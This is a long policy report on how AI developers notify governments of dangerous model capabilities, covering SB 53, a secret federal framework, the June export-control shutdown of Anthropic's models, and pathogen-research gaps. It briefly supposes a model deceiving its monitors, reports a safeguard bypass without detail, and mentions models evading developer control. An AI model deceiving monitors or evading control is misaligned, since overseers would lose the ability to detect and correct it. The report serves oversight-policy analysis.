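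About a dozen frontier developers are unlikely to send Cal OES more reports than it can handle, but the public might, because California has about 39 million residents and many have complaints about chatbots. If Cal OES handles messages in order of arrival, a report of a stolen model could wait behind a hundred about rude or mistaken answers.

California could adapt a method that CISA uses for software flaws, and Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested developing something similar for AI capabilities. Staff answer a fixed series of questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much harm would follow. The answers lead to one of four instructions, from monitoring the flaw to dealing with it as soon as possible. The method doesn't require a precise estimate of risk, and two people who give the same answers will reach the same decision.

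For AI, the most useful questions would be whether the danger is continuing, whether other companies' models might share it, whether anyone outside the company could reduce it, and how strong the evidence is. Suppose a developer reports that a model deceived its monitors by a method that would probably work on rival systems. Nobody has been hurt, but the danger is continuing and other companies could check their models for it today, so Cal OES should pass the warning on immediately. A report of a serious injury caused by a fault the company has already fixed would need careful investigation but would be less urgent.

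Cal OES is gaining some of the expertise it needs for this. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there. Another co-author has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. State governments have to compete with companies like these when they recruit.

The law also limits where a report can go next. Under the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a legal database, Cal OES or the Attorney General can send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include other states, foreign governments or private companies. If a report showed that rival models shared a dangerous fault, the list would therefore exclude the companies best placed to fix it.

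### What secrecy protects and what it costs

To show convincingly that a model can help someone make a weapon, a threshold notice would ideally describe which difficult step the model solved and what it answered, but that description could also help an attacker. The notice might also reveal to competitors how the company tests or trains its models. Companies therefore omit or redact such details, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence about AI-accelerated research, and governments classify them.

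The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose each organisation that receives a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten organisations and about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99^100). De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access to advanced models under the government's informal arrangements in the summer of 2026.

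Restricting a warning too tightly can keep it from people who need it. To read a classified notice, a person needs a security clearance, a reason to know and an approved place to read it. Most hospital managers, software engineers and state emergency planners have none of these. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some state officials and infrastructure companies, but the checks often take months, longer than the 30 days the federal framework allows for government access to a model. The people who need the warning must therefore already have clearances when it arrives.

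Two governments may also have different information about the same model. The European Commission may have a full Model Report on an American model while the NSA has classified results on the model's cyber capabilities. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have a confidentiality arrangement. American officials would need permission to share their classified results with the Commission. Britain and the United States have more practice at working together, since their AI safety institutes jointly tested some models in 2024.

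Intelligence agencies have a partial solution called a tearline, a second version of a secret report with the sensitive details removed so that a wider group can read it. A threshold notice could work the same way. A page without secrets would list the model, the planned release date, the type of danger, the level of confidence and what each recipient should do. The test results and the model's answers would go in an annex for a few specialists. A hospital can check its supply of antibiotics without knowing which laboratory step a model has mastered.

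Companies could make this easier by writing both versions themselves, because they know which details are sensitive. But a tearline works badly when the warning is useless without those details, such as when defenders must know exactly which weakness to repair.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and reports from employees from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and campaigners cannot obtain them. The exemption should make developers more candid, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether Cal OES ignored a warning. This matters more for AI than for biosecurity, because records laws do not apply to private AI companies. A request for the university's own records exposed the unreported infection at Texas A&M, but the public could only have requested the government's copy of an AI company's report. The state's annual summaries would be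 much more useful if they included what officials did about each type of report.

### The nuclear precedent

Since the 1940s, the US Atomic Energy Act has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call this "born secret". People need a special clearance to see it, and the United States shares some of it with Britain under a 1958 agreement.

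Under this system, a company whose model produced a good weapon design during a test might be holding restricted data that its own staff had no clearance to read. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration found a way for the company to use the government's knowledge without learning the secrets. Government specialists have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024. They later gave the company a list of warning signs that its engineers were allowed to read, and Anthropic used it to build a filter for suspicious conversations.

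The nuclear rules have not always worked. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had put together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. Knowledge is easier to control when only a few laboratories have it, but biological knowledge is spread across thousands of universities, hospitals and companies.

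The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and no law makes biological information secret from the moment it is created. A company's own biology tests are therefore not classified, though the government's analysis of them might be. This leaves the company free to warn a vaccine manufacturer or a foreign government, but nobody has given it a secure channel, a list of approved recipients or clear rules about what to leave out.

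### The federal framework that nobody has published

Secrecy affects the rules for notices as well as the notices themselves. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had met its deadline for the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409, but it would not say what the document contained or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials explained the framework to a group of invited companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among those that would learn the details, along with the three that had commented.

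The executive order describes the framework only in general terms. The framework is supposed to include a process for deciding whether a model is covered, and rules for confidentiality, security and intellectual property while officials have access.

Most of the other information about the framework comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records in August and sued on 1 September. It argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government released 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026) thought they revealed very little, and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew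 what the framework contained.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of withheld documents, which included the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order. The other 28 records, totalling 46 pages, were messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

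The earliest message on this list is dated 25 June, so the government was approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework. It drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Early warning of a powerful cyber model may therefore go to companies that already buy from its developer, though a small water utility that buys no frontier AI may need the warning just as much.

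More than two dozen organisations from the left and right, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, asked the White House to publish the secret framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked officials how much influence industry had over it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). That is a fair question, since three of the companies most affected had commented on the draft and most of their smaller rivals had not seen even the final version.

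### Is the secrecy justified?

The government argues that publication could cause grave damage to national security, reveal confidential business information, and expose private discussions among officials and lawyers. It also relies on a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information companies share with the government. As of early November, no court appears to have ruled on these arguments.

There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. Publishing the tests would make them easier to game and would show a hostile government which abilities American officials fear most. Publishing a list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for an unreleased model. Companies may also be more willing to discuss their weaknesses if they know competitors will not read about them.

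These reasons apply much better to the tests and the partners than to the framework itself. The benchmarking process is classified separately, and a seven-page document probably has little room for technical secrets. In August a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggests that the framework was not classified then. The explanation later changed, and the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. Officials may have classified it in the meantime, or the first official may have been speaking imprecisely.

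Secrecy also makes the framework less effective. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms left out of the briefings might not join because they know too little about the framework. The government may then never learn about their models. Allies also lack information. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and this was still unclear when Conner wrote about the framework that October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

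De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some details secret, but points to export controls as a better example. For decades, the government has published the performance limits at which controls apply to encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes publishing the types of capability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence, the criteria for choosing partners, and annual figures on how many models officials reviewed and what they decided.

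An AI capability is harder to specify than the length of an encryption key, so a public threshold would be less precise, but it would still help. A developer that reads "able to break into well-defended networks without human help" would know to ask the government about its new model, and an adversary would learn almost nothing from it. The government should publish the procedure and general thresholds, and keep the tests, results and names of partners secret.

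### Why is a biological warning harder to pass on?

Most software flaws can be fixed by the company that makes the software. A researcher who finds one tells the company, usually in private, and gives it time to write a patch, often ninety days. The flaw receives a standard number in a public database, the company releases the patch, and its customers install it. Attackers take advantage of some customers who are slow to do so, but everyone knows roughly what to do.

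A warning that an AI model is good at cyberattacks can feed into this system, because defenders can use the model to find flaws and report each one to its owner. They need to keep each flaw secret only until its owner fixes it, because it is then much less useful to an attacker. The government can therefore plan for a limited period of secrecy.

If a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, the possible defenders include vaccine makers, hospitals, public health laboratories and companies that manufacture DNA to order. Each could do something, but none can remove people's vulnerability to the virus the way a software company can patch a flaw, and a vaccine might take months or years. The information also stays dangerous for much longer than details of a software flaw. A description of how to make a pathogen more harmful could be as useful to an attacker in ten years as it is now, so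 there may never be a safe date to publish it.

O'Brien and colleagues' two examples show the difference. In the cyber example, the government and the developer protect infrastructure before release. In the biological example, someone improves an openly available design tool so that it gives real help in designing pathogens. The coordinator's reports let governments follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures. These efforts are worthwhile, but much of the benefit would come after the tool was in use.

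The legal protections for biological test results are also weaker. The 2015 law that the government cited to withhold the federal framework covers cyber threats, so a company that shared biological results would have to rely on more general protections, such as the one for confidential business information.

Warnings about biological risks can work more like warnings about software flaws when there is a product to fix. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software used by DNA manufacturers often missed them. They told the software's makers in confidence, helped develop an update, and published their findings in October 2025, limiting the most sensitive data to approved researchers. The updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

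That success depended on a specific weakness in software that a few organisations controlled. Many biological threshold notices would be vaguer, such as a notice that a model is good at explaining to beginners why their experiments have failed. A DNA manufacturer could not add that to its list of suspicious sequences, because the beginner might be ordering ordinary materials. The developer can restrict such a model, but the coordinator could give everyone else little more than a general warning to prepare.

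## What can a government do once it has been told?

A government that learns of a dangerous model can file the information, test the model, warn defenders, ask the developer to wait, restrict who can use the model, or have it taken off the market. The EU's AI Act provides for responses as strong as removal from the market. The United States has no law written for the purpose, but in June 2026 it issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models the same day. Another company's report, not a notice from Anthropic, is said to have prompted the order.

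### Six responses and their legal basis

| Response | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| File the notice | State laws for incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The AI Act's rules on notices and incident reports |
| Test the model | Only if the developer agrees, as under Executive Order 14409 | Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access, including to source code |
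| Warn defenders | Agencies can advise anyone, but can order only federal bodies to fix their systems | The Commission can alert national authorities, whose cybersecurity teams issue warnings under a separate EU law |
| Ask for a delay | A request needs no legal power, and the company can refuse | Article 93 provides for a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make a company's promises binding |
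| Restrict access | Export controls, on a disputed reading of the law | Article 93 |
| Order withdrawal | No law written for AI models, though a strict export control can have the same effect | Article 93, for the EU market only |

The Commission's powers are clear but may be slow to use. It has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and it can demand new safety measures only if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and fine a company that ignores the request.

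US federal officials can ask a developer for access or a delay, and they can impose an export control that makes a model unusable for most of its customers. They have no clear power to order intermediate measures such as a test, a short pause or a specific repair.

Restricting or withdrawing a model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at certain chokepoints.

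### April: a head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's later *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company showed at the launch that the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic gave early access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to find their own flaws before attackers had anything similar. Fable 5, a version for general use with more safeguards, followed on 9 June, so those organisations had about two months of early access.

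No government ordered any of this. The most useful response to the danger was to give defenders early access, which the developer could do without anyone's permission.

Anthropic's announcement changed federal policy. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, to it. But the announcement was public, so it is weak evidence of what a confidential notice would have achieved.

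The government also tried to influence who could use the model. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the administration opposed expanding civilian access to Mythos while the NSA kept using it, and later urged banks to adopt the technology. Officials may have had good reasons to limit access, but the NSA had the same conflict of interest over Mythos as it has over software flaws.

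### June: a warning from another company

Officials knew a good deal about Fable 5 before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

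The new information came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also builds its own models. According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon gave the administration a report on a way around the safeguards, and this raised concern about China's access to Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the problem to be in Fable 5. The two accounts are consistent, because Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, and anyone who got past Fable's extra safeguards could in principle use those abilities.

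The administration seems to have asked before it gave an order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

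On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other companies' models could find without a bypass. No tester had found a method that defeated Fable's safeguards across a wide range of cyber tasks, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

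If Anthropic was right, the order took very little away from attackers. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not publish the evidence that might have contradicted it, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Although the order was meant to improve security, it also cut off access for Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best teams testing the models, in the middle of an evaluation.

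In the June case, officials already knew what the models could do, and they acted because they came to doubt that the safeguards would hold. A threshold notice may not reveal that kind of problem, because a company can send a complete and honest notice about a capability months before anyone finds a weakness in its safeguards. A government therefore also needs to hear about failed safeguards, including from customers, rivals and outside researchers.

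### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The department had never sent one this broad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* also notes that there is no known earlier use of export controls in this way.

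Commerce relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The department's own regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

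The first ground requires the model to count as "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Commerce did not say what that other item was. It had previously claimed authority over a model's weights or source code, but not over the model itself.

It also had to treat remote use of a model as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the model stays on a server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and that advice was still on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not clearly have that power already.

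On the second ground, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The problem is that the rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign person, so a Canadian programmer needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer.

A company with programmers in that position soon sued. Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, describing the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that no existing export classification covers models hosted in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company also accused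 the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Anthropic did not join the case.

A week after Legion sued, the government relaxed the controls. This removed the most urgent reason for an injunction and may have allowed the government to avoid a ruling on its powers. Uncertainty about those powers constrains other developers almost as much as a clear power would, because few companies with a new product to sell would want to spend months in court to settle the question.

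### How the models came back

The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the government relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had restored it worldwide by the next day.

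Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, but did not explain what had changed. Axios found it unclear how the company had dealt with the original concern. Lutnick also kept the right to change the licence requirements later and the list of approved organisations at any time.

Anthropic's promises are easier to identify. It agreed to give federal officials its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard bypasses, with an agreed response to each level. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether one bypass justified recalling a product.

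The order's lasting effect was therefore on future models. Anthropic had already let officials test Fable before launch, but it now had a strong reason to satisfy them before releasing another model.

### GPT-5.6: a delay by request

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. It showed the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before launching them on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government.

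OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to release the models to everyone that day. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The approval came 12 days after the limited launch.

This is the closest of the year's cases to the sequence that advocates of threshold notices have in mind. A developer told the government about an unreleased model, officials asked for time, and the developer agreed. Neither side published what the officials learned in those 12 days, or whether the partners fixed anything. The notice clearly changed the release date, but it is unknown whether it made anyone safer.

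By September OpenAI was restricting a model under its own policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company announced that its Astra model had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It said it would soon release the model broadly but limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. This response was much more precise than the June order because it restricted only the abilities that had crossed the threshold.

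### December: a warning without the details

The cryptography announcement of 5 December 2026 is the best evidence so far that telling a government first can help. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They kept their methods secret and wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

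The government had already issued a warning on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The newer US standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The NSA told operators to find and remove several older methods, but did not say whether any of these was the weak one. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change.

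Eight companies supported the warning the same day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. British and Australian agencies also joined the call, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). A cryptographer interviewed in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare". A government is well suited to respond this way. If two AI companies had told every bank and hospital to replace its cryptography without explaining why, many would have suspected a sales pitch.

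The clearest change so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. A presidential order from June had given federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that national security systems already had a separate deadline of 1 January. The NSA's announcement added urgency to these dates, but the agency cannot order a private company to meet them.

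The public part of the warning went badly because, within a week, anyone following the news had heard that AI threatened both the old cryptographic methods and the new ones. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a type of mathematics behind some of the newer standards. It had shared this result too with the government beforehand, and independent cryptographers thought the attack impractical. On 2 December, the NSA was urging everyone to adopt the newer standards.

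*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On 5 December the companies and the government issued coordinated statements to calm people, and an official told reporters that nobody needed to hoard food. A single agreed statement on 2 December, explaining that the lattice result was unrelated, would probably have prevented some of this.

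Outsiders cannot tell how much time the notice gave the government to prepare its advice. The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates, so it may have been weeks or months.

The December case was also unusually easy. Replacement standards already existed, so defenders could act on the warning. The companies relied on the weak cryptography themselves and wanted everyone else to repair it too. Their notice was also about flaws in other people's systems, whereas a threshold notice gives officials a reason to delay the company's own product.

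### Licensing, a necessary power, or proof that cooperation works?

Some critics say the events of June amounted to a licensing system that Congress never approved and that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed. Four days before the Anthropic letter, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that mandatory approval would need a basis in statute, which the order does not claim. After the letter, developers had good reason to seek approval anyway. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

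The complaint comes from the right as well as the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that the administration probably did not know either. Companies can plan more easily around strict rules than around unpredictable officials, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry wished for a return to the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured.

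The Center for American Progress worries most about abuse. A president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access to a model before an election, and could do either in secret. These examples are hypothetical, but no published rule would prevent them.

Other critics accept the power but object to how the government used it. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that the government should have this power but calls its use in June arbitrary and after the fact. The article also suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

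The timing of OpenAI's limited launch weakens the theory that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took it as evidence that Anthropic was not a special case. OpenAI did receive a request, while Anthropic received an order. But Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request first, so the difference could reflect how each company responded rather than a grudge.

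The administration and the companies are more optimistic and say voluntary cooperation is working. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). When the cryptography findings became public, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' duty to act responsibly to their promises in the accord.

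The events in December show that competing companies can tell a government about a serious discovery, keep it secret and support a common warning without a legal duty to report. But the government had shut down one of the two companies' best models six months earlier, so the companies might not have cooperated without the threat of compulsion. The real test of a voluntary system will come when a company refuses a request. In June, according to the available reports, the government responded to a refusal with an order.

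The first two groups of critics agree more than they appear to. The Center for American Progress also thinks the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and concedes that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. Both groups want a law that defines this power. They disagree mostly about how much to trust officials until Congress passes one.

### Which powers should come with a notice?

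Several proposals would give governments defined powers to use once they receive a report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers one of the more complete designs, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours.

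A government agency could then coordinate an emergency response to limit the harm. It could investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model and the company's documents. It could also require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, including companies that had reported nothing. This last power would add an option missing from the American list, between a request and a near-total ban.

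Ortega's definition of an incident fits the June case. If Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable had depended on its safeguards, a credible report of a bypass would have weakened that argument, and Anthropic would have had to notify the agency within a day of discovering the bypass. The agency could have run its own test of the bypass before deciding whether to restrict anything. Ortega also recognises that customers and other developers may need a way to report, which matters because Amazon had the information first.

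However, the proposal applies to models already in public use. A company that found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would describe it in the national security case but would not have to report it as an incident. Ortega suggests that developers could in principle also write national security cases for models they use internally. A law meant to produce early warnings would need to cover internally used models and give officials the case some weeks before release.

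Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government a narrower power. The company was promoting the confidential draft in Congress, and Politico obtained it and reported on it in October 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* summarises it. Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

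Under the draft, to block the model, Commerce would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block it. The risk would have to meet much the same damage and casualty thresholds as in California's law, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal department could suspend a model.

This would prevent a repeat of June, when the government acted on evidence that no independent party had examined. But a judge may take weeks to decide a technical dispute, and people could misuse the model in the meantime. The 72 hours begin only when the evaluator finishes, so an evaluator could know about a serious danger for some time before it had to report it. The developer could pay its evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence, which would be hard to verify. A company the government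 had just shut down has an obvious reason to want a judge to decide, but that does not make the proposal a bad one.

Members of Congress have also introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress describes both as early attempts to deal with some of the problems that became apparent in June. The Center itself proposes giving the president temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that courts may come to treat model weights as speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

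A good law would probably combine a fast temporary power with a slower review. Officials could pause a release or restrict a dangerous feature for seven days on their own authority, after giving the developer written reasons. To go further, they would need a judge's approval. In June, such a law would have let Commerce act on the day it became alarmed, but required it to show a judge its evidence by 19 June. Anthropic would have known which weakness to fix, and the government could have restricted the cyber features without cutting off customers who used the model to draft legal documents.

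The law should also make the power depend on the danger, not on who reported it or whether anyone did. If officials could pause only the models that developers had reported, developers would be safest saying nothing. Officials should be able to use the same seven days after a developer's notice, a customer's warning or a test of their own.

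## Who falls outside the duty to report, and what happens to those who break it?

A laboratory that takes no federal money and avoids listed pathogens can do dangerous work without telling the US government, and so can an AI developer that stays below the laws' computation thresholds. Those who break a duty to report risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation in California or New York, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the European Union. In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests, and California's law did not cover the best-known case.

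### Privately funded pathogen research

US rules on dangerous biological research mostly apply to federally funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception. It applies regardless of who funds the work, but it covers only listed agents. A company that funds its own research could therefore make an unlisted virus more transmissible without any federal review.

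Nobody knows how much privately funded research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens there is. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) puts the private sector's share of American pathogen research at roughly a quarter, but that figure includes routine work. White House officials could not tell GAO how much of the research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded. Officials had limited the 2017 framework to federal grants because they understood at the time that federal money paid for most such work.

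At least once, someone has warned the government without being required to. In April 2021 an official at a research institution told the select agent program about planned experiments that could enhance the virus that causes COVID-19. That November, CDC added to its list any virus made by deliberately combining the COVID-19 virus with the SARS virus. This is close to what supporters of threshold notices hope for, since the warning came before the experiment and went to an agency that could regulate it. But the new rule was too narrow to cover combining two strains of the COVID-19 virus, which researchers at Boston University reported doing in 2022.

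On 20 July 2026, the government finally replaced its older policies with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, and an independent body will review borderline proposals. Scientists who find that a funded project may have become dangerous must stop work and notify their agency within 24 hours, a deadline that EcoHealth's grant did not have. If they fail to recognise and report the danger, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

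Under the July 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal money must also report each year on dangerous research funded by others. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to a footnote, covering every institution would require a new law. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order behind the policy, called for a strategy on research without federal funding by November 2025. The policy leaves further action to a working group.

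### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside she found people in lab coats, freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes what happened next.

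Harper told the county and the FBI. About two months later, according to local officials, the FBI said it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. The officials then asked CDC for help, but said its staff hung up on them several times. CDC visited in May 2023, after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened.

CDC's staff read the labels and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Many vials had coded labels or none. CDC did not test any of them, even after local officials offered to pay. A CDC official wrote that there was no urgent need because most of what staff had identified was neither a select agent nor a serious threat to public health. CDC's finding of no evidence of select agents therefore depended on labels written by a company that was selling fraudulent COVID-19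 tests. In July, while clearing the building, local officials reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola", which is a select agent. They had destroyed the contents by the time CDC replied the next morning.

CDC told Newsweek that the committee's report contained numerous inaccuracies. It said it had responded to local requests and had no authority to investigate or seize samples unilaterally. If CDC is right about its powers, a federal agency with expertise in dangerous pathogens could not act on its own against a laboratory that had never registered. The committee thought CDC could at least have tested suspected select agents or put the town in touch with another federal laboratory.

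The committee concluded that nobody knows how many similar laboratories exist, because there is no system for finding them. It also found that the company had bought pathogens from reputable American suppliers, apparently without any vetting. The committee called for comprehensive federal regulation.

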